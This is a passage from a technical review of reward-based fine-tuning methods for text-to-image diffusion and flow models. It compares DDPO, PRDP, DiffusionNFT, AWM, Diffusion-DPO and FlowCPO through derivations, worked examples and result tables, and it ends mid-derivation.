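A shortage of computation is not the main reason DDPO did worse. Anil and colleagues count a training pass as three ordinary passes through the network. Applying their formula to the T2I-CompBench++ runs with 50 denoising steps gives about 5.1 million passes for DDPO and 1.3 million for GRAFT. DDPO and GRAFT generated similar numbers of images, 25,600 and 22,400 respectively, which makes this the fairer of the two main comparisons.

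On GenAI-Bench, GRAFT generated more images than DDPO (160,000 against 16,000) and used more computation (about 8.5 million passes against 3.2 million). But GRAFT's best-of-four version improved on the original model by 3.1 points with only 6,400 images and about 0.4 million passes.

The researchers also made a real effort to tune DDPO. They started from its official code and the settings that Black and colleagues had used, including a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a clipping range of 0.0001. They then tried several changes on GenAI-Bench:

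- With learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ and much wider clipping ranges of 0.1 and 0.2, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed after about 150 steps.
- Adding a KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the reward rose only a little. A strong penalty held the model near its starting point, and a weak one did too little to control the noise.
- Adding a running average of each prompt's rewards as well made training the smoothest of all, but the gain was still modest.

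These tests make a simple mistake in the settings less likely, but a more basic problem remains. DDPO had very little data for each prompt. It generated 32 images per round, compared with 256 in the original DDPO experiments. Over the whole run, it generated ten images per prompt on GenAI-Bench and fewer than five on T2I-CompBench++, compared with about 1,100 for each of the 45 animals in the original aesthetic experiment. A running average for each prompt is of little use when it is based on a handful of images, most of them from older versions of the model.

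GRPO's groups avoid this problem. In the main results, selection beat DDPO, but no GRPO-type method was included, so the results don't show that selection beats current RL. The budget was also very small by later standards. Flow-GRPO would use DDPO's 16,000 images in about 14 training steps, and it needed thousands of steps to reach its best scores.

VQAScore was both the training reward and the only measure used to evaluate the images, and the researchers did not ask people to compare them. Some of GRAFT's gain could therefore come from exploiting VQAScore's flaws. This doesn't explain DDPO's failure, because DDPO was trained on the same score.

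### PRDP: DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts

Anil and colleagues attribute DDPO's failure partly to the number of prompts. They cite *PRDP*, in which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that DDPO worked on 45 prompts but broke down on more than 100,000. Both of the 2024 experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained all the weights of its denoising network.

On the 45 prompts, DDPO raised the average HPS v2 score from 0.286 to 0.340. On the large set, it lowered the score on training prompts from 0.269 to 0.246, and some of its images were noise. With PickScore as the reward, DDPO also scored below the original model on the training prompts, but slightly above it on new prompts for paintings and concept art.

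Deng and colleagues suspect that DDPO failed because it could not keep a useful running average of the reward for each prompt. The large run used 512 prompts per round, and each prompt came up only about five times in 1,000 rounds. With so few images per prompt, DDPO falls back on the average for the whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains two images for an easy prompt, "a dog", with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two for "four wolves in the park", with scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Relative to the batch average of 0.625, both dog images get positive advantages and both wolf images get negative ones, so training pushes the model away from even the better wolf image. Relative to the average for its own prompt, 0.4, that image would have an advantage of +0.1.

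In theory, these errors cancel out over many images, but until then the differences between prompts add noise that can obscure the differences between images. To support their explanation, Deng and colleagues turned off the per-prompt average in the 45-prompt experiment, and DDPO became unstable there too.

#### Predicting differences in reward

Their alternative, PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), generates several images for each prompt and trains on pairs of them. Let $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ be the full denoising paths of two images for one prompt, with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$. PRDP minimises

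$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau_a)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau_a)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau_b)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau_b)}-\frac{r_a-r_b}{\alpha}\right)^2 .$$

The formula follows from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for whole paths, where $\log(p^*/p_{\text{base}})$ equals $r/\alpha-\log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$, but it is the same for both images, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels it. A model that predicts every reward difference correctly is the optimum. PRDP also clips its updates, and without clipping it was unstable even on 45 prompts.

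| Average HPS v2 score | Original model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 training prompts | 0.286 | 0.340 | 0.347 |
| Large set, training prompts | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.318 |
| Large set, new prompts from Pick-a-Pic | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.305 |

Deng and colleagues present PRDP as an alternative to policy gradients, but the two are closely related. At the start of training, the two log-ratios are zero. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(\tau_i)$. For a group of $B$ images, the update then follows

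$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)=B\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i .$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. This is GRPO's update without the division by the standard deviation.

Later in training, the log-ratios shrink the updates from pairs whose reward difference the model already predicts. This correction was probably small in the large run, where $\alpha$ was $3\times10^{-6}$, so a reward difference of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 3,300 between the log-ratios.

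PRDP and DDPO each scored 512 images per round in the large experiment. PRDP drew eight images for each of 64 prompts, so it could always compare images for the same prompt, while DDPO drew one image for each of 512 prompts. Deng and colleagues did not report a large run of DDPO with eight images per prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of regression from the benefit of grouping images by prompt. The grouping could account for much of PRDP's lead.

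Another of their tests isolates the effect of fresh samples better than most comparisons. On the 45 prompts, they trained PRDP once offline, on 51,200 images from the original model, and once online, on the same number of images drawn from the model as it changed. Both runs used the same loss and number of updates. The online run matched the offline run's final reward after about ten of its 100 rounds and then kept improving. This is good evidence that fresh samples raise the training reward, though no other scorer or human rater judged the two models.

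Anil and colleagues also tried PRDP and saw no significant improvement. They had no official code, and they used LoRA instead of training all the weights. They followed the published settings closely, including a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, and their main DDPO runs used $3\times10^{-4}$, so this result is weak evidence of how PRDP would perform with proper tuning.

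### Reinforcement learning on 1.5 million prompts

A month before PRDP appeared, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that a policy gradient had succeeded on a far larger set of prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. They compared each image's reward with the batch average, the practice that Deng and colleagues blame for DDPO's instability.

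Their training differed from ordinary DDPO in several other ways. Each round used 2,048 images and trained on five randomly chosen denoising steps instead of all 50. The learning rate was only $2\times10^{-6}$. They also added the ordinary denoising loss on real images from a set of 12 million. Without this loss, the tuned model was more likely to produce grainy, unrealistic images.

Zhang and colleagues ran two selection methods on the same prompts. Repeated selection kept one in 24 of the current model's images, while reward-weighted fine-tuning used images from the original model. Two further baselines, ReFL and DRaFT, used the reward model's gradient.

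| Method | ImageReward, user prompts | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Aesthetic score, user prompts | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 0.414 | 5.783 | – |
| Repeated selection | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | 0.438 | 0.624 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 0.731 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 0.632 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 0.832 | 5.845 | 4 |

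Raters compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. They preferred the policy gradient's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time. Reward-weighted fine-tuning came second with raters, although its ImageReward score was much lower than DRaFT's or ReFL's. These human ratings are stronger evidence than the reward scores in GRAFT or PRDP.

The policy gradient also did best on a task closer to GRAFT's. The prompts asked for two objects together, such as an apple next to an avocado, and an object detector supplied the reward. On objects not in the training prompts, the detection score rose from 0.102 to 0.231 with the policy gradient and to 0.136 with reward weighting, but fell to 0.094 with repeated selection.

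### Why the results differ

The number of prompts alone cannot explain when the policy gradient fails. Zhang and colleagues used about a thousand times as many prompts as the GenAI-Bench experiment, and their training converged. The runs also differed in images per round, what each reward was compared against, and the safeguards against damage.

| | DDPO tested by Anil and colleagues on GenAI-Bench | DDPO tested by Deng and colleagues | PRDP | Policy gradient of Zhang and colleagues |
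|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,600 | Over 100,000 | Over 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| Images per round | 32 | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Images per prompt over the run | 10 | About 5 | About 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Reward compared with | Batch average, or the prompt's running average in one variant | Batch average | Other images for the same prompt | Batch average |
| Extra restraint | KL penalty in some variants | None | KL term | Denoising loss on real images |
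| Training reward | Little or no gain | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Large rounds are one plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues used 64 times as many images per round as Anil and colleagues, which would cut the random error in the averaged gradient by a factor of about eight. The error would be about half that of the DDPO run by Deng and colleagues. The low learning rate would also give errors more time to cancel out, and the real images would limit the damage from bad updates. If this explanation is right, a policy gradient can work on many prompts either by comparing images within a prompt or by using enough images to average out the differences between prompts. The DDPO runs that failed did neither. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

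The weighted baseline also selected much less strongly than GRAFT. Zhang and colleagues scaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 and used them directly as weights, which changes the training distribution only slightly. If the scaled rewards had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, perfect training would raise the mean by 0.3 standard deviations. Keeping the top ten of 100 images would raise it by about 1.7 standard deviations.

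Zhang and colleagues' repeated selection was strict enough, but training diverged. They blame overfitting, because the images in each round come only from the latest model and become less varied. Classifier-free guidance may also have contributed, since they used an even stronger setting than Black and colleagues, for whom it had caused problems in repeated rounds. GRAFT avoids both problems by selecting once, from the original model's images.

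The two rankings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues compared strict, one-round selection with a policy gradient that wasn't working. Zhang and colleagues compared a working policy gradient with mild weighting and an unstable form of repeated selection. Neither team compared strict, one-round selection with a working policy gradient.

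## What training on rejected samples adds: DiffusionNFT and AWM

Flow-GRPO differs from fine-tuning on the best images mainly in that it also learns from bad images and uses step-by-step likelihoods. Two methods from 2025, *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues) and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM), keep the bad images but drop the likelihoods. Both draw new images from the model as it changes and train on good and poor ones with a form of the denoising loss. Both papers report matching Flow-GRPO in a fraction of the time. If that holds, a policy gradient through the sampler is unnecessary, and it becomes more likely that the gain credited to RL comes from learning what to avoid.

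### A loss with a positive and a negative half

NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. The method first turns each image's raw reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1,

$$r = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average for images of the same prompt and $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation over the whole batch. An average image gets 0.5, and an image that beats the average by $Z$ or more gets 1.

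Zheng and colleagues read $r$ as the probability that the image belongs to an imaginary set of good images instead of a set of bad ones. Let $v_{\text{good}}$ and $v_{\text{bad}}$ be the velocities that a perfectly trained flow model would learn from each set. The velocity of the model that drew the images, $v_{\text{old}}$, is a mixture of the two:

$$v_{\text{old}}=\alpha\,v_{\text{good}}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{bad}}.$$

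Here $\alpha$ is the average $r$ of the images that could lie behind the noisy image $x_t$. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(v_{\text{good}}-v_{\text{old}})=(1-\alpha)\,(v_{\text{old}}-v_{\text{bad}}),$$

so moving towards the good images and moving away from the bad ones are the same direction.

The loss uses both sets to find that direction. It defines two velocities on opposite sides of the old one,

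$$v_\theta^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),$$

and fits the positive one to the good images and the negative one to the bad:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\|v_\theta^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-}-v\|^2\Big].$$

As in ordinary flow training, the target $v$ is the added noise minus the image. When the negative velocity moves towards a bad image, the network's real velocity $v_\theta$ must move the opposite way.

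Writing $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ for the change in the network and $e=v-v_{\text{old}}$ for the old model's error on this image turns the loss into

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|e\|^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,d\cdot e+\beta^2\|d\|^2\Big].$$

The middle term pulls the network towards images with $r$ above one half and pushes it away from the rest. The last term limits every change, whatever the image's score. *π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits a closely related loss for robot control in the same way.

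The factor $2r-1$ is the clipped fraction in the definition of $r$, so it is an advantage much like Flow-GRPO's. If the old model describes its own images accurately, $e$ averages to zero at every $x_t$, and the loss is lowest at $v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+2\Delta/\beta$.

### One good image and one bad

Suppose an "image" is a single number and the old model draws 1 and −1 equally often. The image 1 is good ($r=1$) and the image −1 is bad ($r=0$). Halfway through the noising process, at $t=0.5$, either image can produce the noisy value $x_t=0$. The target velocity there is −2 for the good image and 2 for the bad one, so the old model predicts their average, 0.

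With $\beta=1$, the positive velocity is $v_\theta$ and the negative one is $-v_\theta$. The good image adds $(v_\theta+2)^2$ to the loss, and the bad image adds an equal term, $(-v_\theta-2)^2$. Both push the prediction from 0 to −2. The implied clean image is $x_t-t\,v_\theta$, so it becomes 1.

A smaller $\beta$ moves the target further out. At $\beta=0.1$, the minimum is at −20, which corresponds to an image at 10, far beyond the good one. Zheng and colleagues use both 1 and 0.1, and the smaller value makes the reward rise faster. In each round, the model takes only a limited step towards that round's target before new images arrive, so it doesn't have to end up that far out.

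Without the negative term, the loss on the good image still has its minimum at −2, but the gradient is weaker because half the loss is gone. In general, the two-sided loss moves the velocity $2\alpha$ times as far as the positive half alone. DiffusionNFT centres $r$ on one half for every prompt, so $\alpha$ is usually near one half and the two losses have nearly the same target. In this idealised setting, bad images provide a second source of information about a direction that can already be learned from the good ones.

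### The ablation without bad images

Zheng and colleagues found that training without the negative term made "rewards collapse almost instantly". They give no scores or learning curve to show how large or how fast the collapse was. They contrast this result with language models, where fine-tuning on good answers alone remains a strong baseline.

Since the ideal targets nearly coincide, the collapse must come from something the derivation leaves out. One possible cause is a flaw that all the sampled images share, such as blur from few denoising steps. Suppose the flaw shifts both target velocities in the example by −0.4, to −2.4 and 1.6, while the old prediction stays at 0. The good image now pulls the prediction to −2.4 and the bad one pushes it to −1.6. Training on both images gives −2, so the flaw cancels. Training on the good image alone gives −2.4, or an image at 1.2, so the model learns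 the flaw. The next round samples from this model and can add the same flaw again.

Another DiffusionNFT test fits this explanation. Training on images from a deterministic sampler worked better than training on images from a random one, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise. Sample quality matters in DiffusionNFT because the samples serve as training targets, even with the negative term in place. Chance variation in small groups is another possible explanation, because an unusual batch shifts the positive-only update in much the same way as a shared flaw.

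#### Why best-image fine-tuning could still improve

Using the same base model, Liu and colleagues found that online fine-tuning on the best image of each group improved the model during training, though Flow-GRPO improved it more. The procedures differ, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

DiffusionNFT without its negative term still trains on mediocre images. An average image has a weight of 0.5, and only the worst have none. If scores follow a bell curve and $Z$ is their standard deviation, perfect training with these weights and $\beta=1$ would raise the mean score by about 0.7 standard deviations per round. Training only on the best of 24 images would raise it by about 1.95. Both rules fully reproduce a flaw that all the images share, so strict selection gains much more reward for the same damage. The ablation is closer to Liu and colleagues' reward-weighted regression than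 to strict selection, and that regression also failed to improve.

The baselines also sampled from a model that Liu and colleagues updated every 40 steps. DiffusionNFT updates its sampling model after every iteration, and early in training it copies almost all of the new weights. Zheng and colleagues report that copying them completely made training collapse, even when the loss included bad images.

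| | Best-image fine-tuning | DiffusionNFT without the negative term | Full DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an average image | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight of the worst image | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sampling model | Updated every 40 steps | Follows the trained model closely at first | Follows the trained model closely at first |
| Result | Improved, but less than Flow-GRPO | Collapsed | Matched or beat Flow-GRPO |

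The weights in the last column are values of $2r-1$.

Training with the negative term also collapsed when Zheng and colleagues put more weight on the less noisy images. The method is therefore stable only within certain settings, which they tuned for the full loss. Dropping the negative term also removes about half of the restraint on the network's changes. A positive-only version with its own penalty and a slower refresh might have remained stable. The ablation shows that this recipe needed bad images, but it does not show that online fine-tuning cannot work without them.

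### Advantage Weighted Matching

AWM makes the use of bad images more explicit. It multiplies the denoising loss by the advantage $A$, sign included, and adds a penalty for leaving a reference model:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2+\lambda\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2\Big],$$

apart from weights that depend on the noise level. For an above-average image, training lowers the denoising error as usual. For a below-average image, training raises it. Reward-weighted regression never does this.

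The penalty is essential. In the example with images at 1 and −1, advantages of 1 and −1 give an average loss of

$$\tfrac12\big[(v_\theta+2)^2-(v_\theta-2)^2\big]=4v_\theta,$$

which has no minimum, so training could lower the velocity forever. Adding the penalty with $\lambda=1$ and $v_{\text{ref}}=0$ gives $v_\theta^2+4v_\theta$, with its minimum at −2. This is DiffusionNFT's loss in the same example, $(v_\theta+2)^2$, minus a constant.

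The match arises because, when the advantages in a group sum to zero, the terms $A\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ roughly cancel, leaving a signed pull and a fixed restraint, as in DiffusionNFT. The default settings are also close: both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 1 in the main single-reward experiments, and AWM's newer version uses a moving average of the trained model as its reference, much as DiffusionNFT does for $v_{\text{old}}$. The main differences are the clipping of the advantages, the weights on noise levels and which model generates the images. AWM generates them with the current model, apparently without the collapse that DiffusionNFT suffered in that setting. Its reference still lags behind the current model, which may keep it stable.

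#### How it relates to the policy gradient

The central theorem in *Advantage Weighted Matching* relates this loss to DDPO, the step-by-step policy gradient that Flow-GRPO builds on. At each noise level, before the model is updated on the images it has drawn, DDPO's expected gradient equals the gradient of the signed denoising loss times a positive constant. The result assumes that the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, but a sampler with ten coarse steps does so only approximately.

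The proof assumes that a pair of neighbouring noisy images has the same joint distribution whether the sampler produced it by removing noise or the training program produced it by adding noise to the finished image. The advantage depends only on the finished image, so once that image and the current noisy image are known, the remaining randomness in the sampler's step gives no further information about the reward. The policy gradient fits the whole step, including this randomness, while the denoising loss fits the step's average.

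The two therefore point the same way on average, but the policy gradient is noisier. In the example, the clean target velocities are ±2, with a variance of 4. According to the paper's formula, using the result of one sampling step from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.4$ as the target would add 3.2 to the variance, for a total of 7.2. Finer steps make each target noisier but also give more targets to average.

The difference can be far larger for real pictures, since a moderately noisy picture leaves little doubt about the clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the measured variance at one noise level was 126 for the clean target and about 96,000 for the noisy one. When the researchers trained image models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, the noisy target gave consistently worse FID than the clean one under the same settings. These tests confirm the effect on ordinary training but include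 no rewards, and in RL the randomness of the advantages adds noise to both methods.

This result weakens Black and colleagues' explanation that DDPO beat reward-weighted regression because it used exact likelihoods. With signed weights and fresh samples, the denoising loss gives the same direction as the policy gradient, with less noise. Their regression baseline used only positive weights and went a long time between new samples, and either is now a more likely cause.

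### How much faster than Flow-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same group size, learning rate and number of groups per round as Flow-GRPO. They didn't use classifier-free guidance, and leaving it out lowers the starting GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.24. For the direct comparison, DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO both generated training images in ten steps. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in wall-clock time across four tasks, but don't give GPU hours. The next table shows the scores when both methods started without guidance.

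| Reward | Flow-GRPO score | Iterations | DiffusionNFT score | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 | 4,000 | 0.98 | 1,000 |
| Text accuracy | 0.96 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 | 4,000 | 24.03 | 2,000 |

The final scores are close on GenEval and text, so the main difference there is speed. In the PickScore runs, DiffusionNFT scored higher on UnifiedReward (3.40 to 3.17) but Flow-GRPO scored higher on the aesthetic score (6.42 to 6.17); neither model was trained on these scorers. In *MotionEdit*, Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025) later trained two image editors with DiffusionNFT's loss and a reward for correct movement, and they report improvements over both original models.

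Part of DiffusionNFT's advantage over the published Flow-GRPO results comes from dropping guidance. In the table, Flow-GRPO without guidance beats the public Flow-GRPO models, which were trained with guidance, on all three rewards. The difference between DiffusionNFT's 1,000 iterations and the public GenEval model's more than 5,000 therefore reflects both the loss and guidance.

AWM's comparison does include GPU hours. The researchers first used a sampler with Flow-GRPO's settings, including guidance, and then moved to a better sampler without guidance.

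| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | AWM, first settings | AWM, newer settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95, 8.0 times faster | 16.5 times faster to 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.89 in 17.6 hours, 23.6 times faster | 0.92 in 21.8 hours, 19.1 times faster |
| PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.02 in 91 hours, 10.5 times faster | 23.11 in 27.6 hours, 34.7 times faster |

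On FLUX.1 Dev, a larger flow model with 12 billion parameters, AWM was 8.5 times faster on text and 6.8 times faster on PickScore. The first settings give the fairer comparison, and with them AWM was 8 to 24 times faster on Stable Diffusion. Changing the sampler, guidance and other settings then tripled the speed on PickScore but slightly reduced it on text, so these settings can matter as much as some differences between methods.

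The Flow-GRPO runs behind these ratios stopped below the text and PickScore results that Liu and colleagues published. Ratios of the time taken to reach a lower score could favor either method, depending on the shape of the learning curves. Comparing scores after nearly equal GPU time avoids this problem. With the newer settings, AWM reached a PickScore of 24.03 in 992 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO reached 23.01 in 956.

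#### Where the speed comes from

Using less compute per update explains only part of AWM's 16.5-fold speed-up on GenEval. Counting network passes as before, Flow-GRPO needs about 1,200 for a group of 24 images, or 2,400 with guidance. AWM's newer version, with 14 sampling steps and six noise levels per image, needs 912: 336 for sampling, 432 for training and 144 for the reference model. Flow-GRPO therefore uses at most 2.6 times as many passes per group, so most of the speed-up comes from AWM needing fewer groups.

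Less noise in the targets is one explanation for that, but the weights on noise levels also changed. Unlike Flow-GRPO, AWM's newer version weights the loss by $t$, which emphasises the early, noisy steps. DiffusionNFT was also more stable when those steps had more weight. TempFlow-GRPO keeps the policy gradient but changes how it treats the steps, and according to the AWM paper it is 2.8 times faster than Flow-GRPO on GenEval. Treating the steps better can therefore speed up a policy gradient too, though no reported version closes the whole gap.

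### Separating bad samples from a better loss

Whether these methods count as RL depends on the definition. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) defines a policy gradient as the gradient of an action's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. AWM fits this definition if the whole image counts as the action and the denoising loss replaces its log-probability, and its developers call it a policy-gradient method. Zheng and colleagues present DiffusionNFT as a supervised-learning alternative to policy gradients. The two losses are nearly the same, so readers can infer little about the training from the label.

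Neither method needs a gradient through the sampler or the probability of any sampling step. Their results are good evidence that step-by-step likelihoods are unnecessary for Flow-GRPO's gains and probably slow training. The evidence that training on bad samples helps is weaker. Comparing AWM with Flow-GRPO can't show whether they help, because both methods use them. AWM's ablations vary the number of noise levels, the sampling model, the penalty and the sampler, but none removes the below-average images. The remaining evidence is DiffusionNFT's collapse without bad samples, reported without figures, and Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which online DPO beat fine-tuning on the best images.

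Four runs would separate the effect of training on bad samples from the effect of AWM's better-behaved loss. Flow-GRPO and AWM would each run once with their usual advantages and once with every negative advantage set to zero. All four runs would need the same sampler, guidance, refresh schedule and weights on noise levels, with the learning rate and penalty tuned separately for each. If removing the negative advantages hurt both methods about equally, bad samples would matter under either loss. If AWM without negative advantages still beat the full Flow-GRPO, the loss would matter more than the bad samples.

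A fifth run could test why bad samples help. It would give the best of 24 images a weight of 1, then subtract 1/24 from every image's weight, leaving the best with 0.96 and each of the others with −0.04. These weights sum to zero, so they cancel shared flaws as AWM's advantages do, but they don't distinguish among the other 23 images. If this run matched AWM, rejected images would be useful mainly for correcting the sampler's flaws. If AWM still did clearly better, the finer ranking of the images, including which ones to avoid most, would be useful in itself.

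## Training once on a fixed set of preferred images

DiffusionNFT and AWM generate new images throughout training. It takes less compute to fine-tune the generator with the denoising loss on a fixed set of images that people or a reward model preferred. If the set already exists, the developer doesn't have to generate or score any images. Researchers have mostly compared this procedure with DPO, which can train on the same preferred images but also uses the rejected ones. These comparisons don't include policy-gradient methods, but they show more directly than most of the RL experiments what rejected images add.

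### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023 under the name Diffusion-DPO. The training program adds noise to both images of a pair and asks how the network's denoising error differs from the original model's. For the preferred image, the difference is

$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2,$$

and $\Delta^l$ is the same quantity for the rejected image. The loss is

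$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta_t\,(\Delta^l-\Delta^w)\big),$$

where $\beta_t$ is a positive constant for each noise level. The loss falls when the error on the preferred image drops relative to the error on the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both images. With $\beta_t=100$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 if the preferred error drops by 0.01 and the rejected error doesn't change. If the preferred error instead rises by 0.01 and the rejected error rises by 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

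Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, saw this happen on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both errors tended to rise during training while the gap widened, and long runs produced over-saturated colours and odd textures. Their remedy shrinks the push away from the rejected image whenever it would also raise the error on the preferred image. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images, and $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive, they cap the push's weight at $\|g_w\|^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. In practice they estimate this limit from the network's outputs, because computing it from the full gradients made each training step about 70% slower.

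### The same images help one model and harm another

The usual training set for these comparisons is Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of human choices between two images for the same prompt. Without ties, it has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. Fu and colleagues scored Diffusion-DPO and fine-tuning on only the preferred images, for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The CLIP score in the table measures how well an image matches its prompt.

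| Model and training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, original | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | 0.348 | −0.05 |
| SD 1.5, preferred images only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.359 | 0.66 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.355 | 0.17 |
| SDXL, original | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.385 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, preferred images only | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.381 | 0.85 |
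| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 0.384 | 1.02 |

On SD 1.5, the simpler method won on all five scores. On SDXL, it lowered all five, while Diffusion-DPO raised three and slightly lowered the other two.

*SUDO* (2025) reports the same pattern, with CLIP gains on SD 1.5 of 1.17 points for fine-tuning and 0.61 for DPO, but a substantial loss for fine-tuning on SDXL. Win rates in *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that fine-tuning made SDXL worse. By PickScore, the InPO method beat the fine-tuned SDXL on 88% of prompts but the original SDXL on only 79%. These replications are not fully independent, because Fu and colleagues evaluated public versions of the tuned models where they could, and other groups may have evaluated the same ones.

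Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the images. Other models generated them, including Dreamlike and an early version of SDXL, and Wallace and colleagues judged their quality to be between that of SD 1.5 and SDXL. Fine-tuning makes a model's output more like its training images, which are better than what SD 1.5 produces but mostly worse than what SDXL produces.

If the images in the set score lower on average than the model's own, choosing the better image of each pair can make up for only a small gap. If scores in the set followed a bell curve, the better of two images would average 0.56 standard deviations above the set's mean. A model whose own images average more than that would get worse even if it learned the preferred images perfectly.

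The scores after training fit this explanation well. Both models had learned to imitate the same pictures, so their scores moved closer together. The original models are 0.95 apart on ImageReward in the table, but the fine-tuned ones are 0.19 apart. On 500 other prompts, *ToPO* (2026) reports almost the same ImageReward for the fine-tuned models, 0.642 for SD 1.5 and 0.647 for SDXL.

Diffusion-DPO is less prone to this problem. Its ideal target is the original model's distribution, tilted towards what people prefer. This target doesn't depend on which model made the pairs, as long as they cover the kinds of images the tuned model produces. Whatever the two images in a pair have in common largely cancels out. This protected SDXL from the set's weaker images, but it also kept SD 1.5 from fully learning what made the set's images better than its own.

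The SD 1.5 result is therefore weak evidence that selection helps. Much of the gain may come from copying better models, and training on the rejected images might have produced some of it too. A run on one randomly chosen image from each pair would show how much the human choices contributed, but none of these comparisons includes one.

Fine-tuning and preference training can also be used in sequence. Lu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning SD 1.5 on the preferred images before preference training, but starting preference training directly from the base model for SDXL. With their own DPO-style method, fine-tuning first raised the median PickScore on SD 1.5 from 21.76 to 21.89 and improved the three other scores they measured. Fu and colleagues' proposed safeguard also closes most of the gap. With it, Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 reached an ImageReward of 0.62 and scored higher than fine-tuning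 on three of the five measures.

### FlowCPO: selecting from the model's own images

*FlowCPO* removes the difference in image source. Han and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. They built three sets this way, one scored by GenEval, one by text accuracy, and one by an equal mix of PickScore, HPS v2.1 and CLIP score.

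On each set, they compared Flow-DPO and their own method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the best image. Each run took 2,000 steps with 16 examples per step, and they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They repeated every run five times. The standard deviation on GenEval and text accuracy was about 0.015 or less, so most of the gaps below are much larger than the variation between runs.

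#### How the three losses differ

FlowCPO uses the mirrored velocities of DiffusionNFT, $v_\theta^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$, but fits them to fixed pairs instead of fresh images:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta^{+}(x_t^w)-v^w\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta^{-}(x_t^l)-v^l\|^2 .$$

Here $v^w$ and $v^l$ are the usual targets, noise minus image, and $v_{\text{old}}$ comes from a moving average of the trained model's weights. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$, this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

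Han and colleagues classify the three methods by the divergence each minimises. Fine-tuning and FlowCPO minimise a forward KL divergence, which averages over the training images. Fine-tuning uses only the preferred images, while FlowCPO also uses the dispreferred ones. Han and colleagues classify Flow-DPO as an implicit reverse KL method, which averages over images the model generates.

They also derive an exact link between FlowCPO and a stripped-down Flow-DPO that subtracts the rejected image's error from the preferred image's error. With $\lambda=1$ and $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$,

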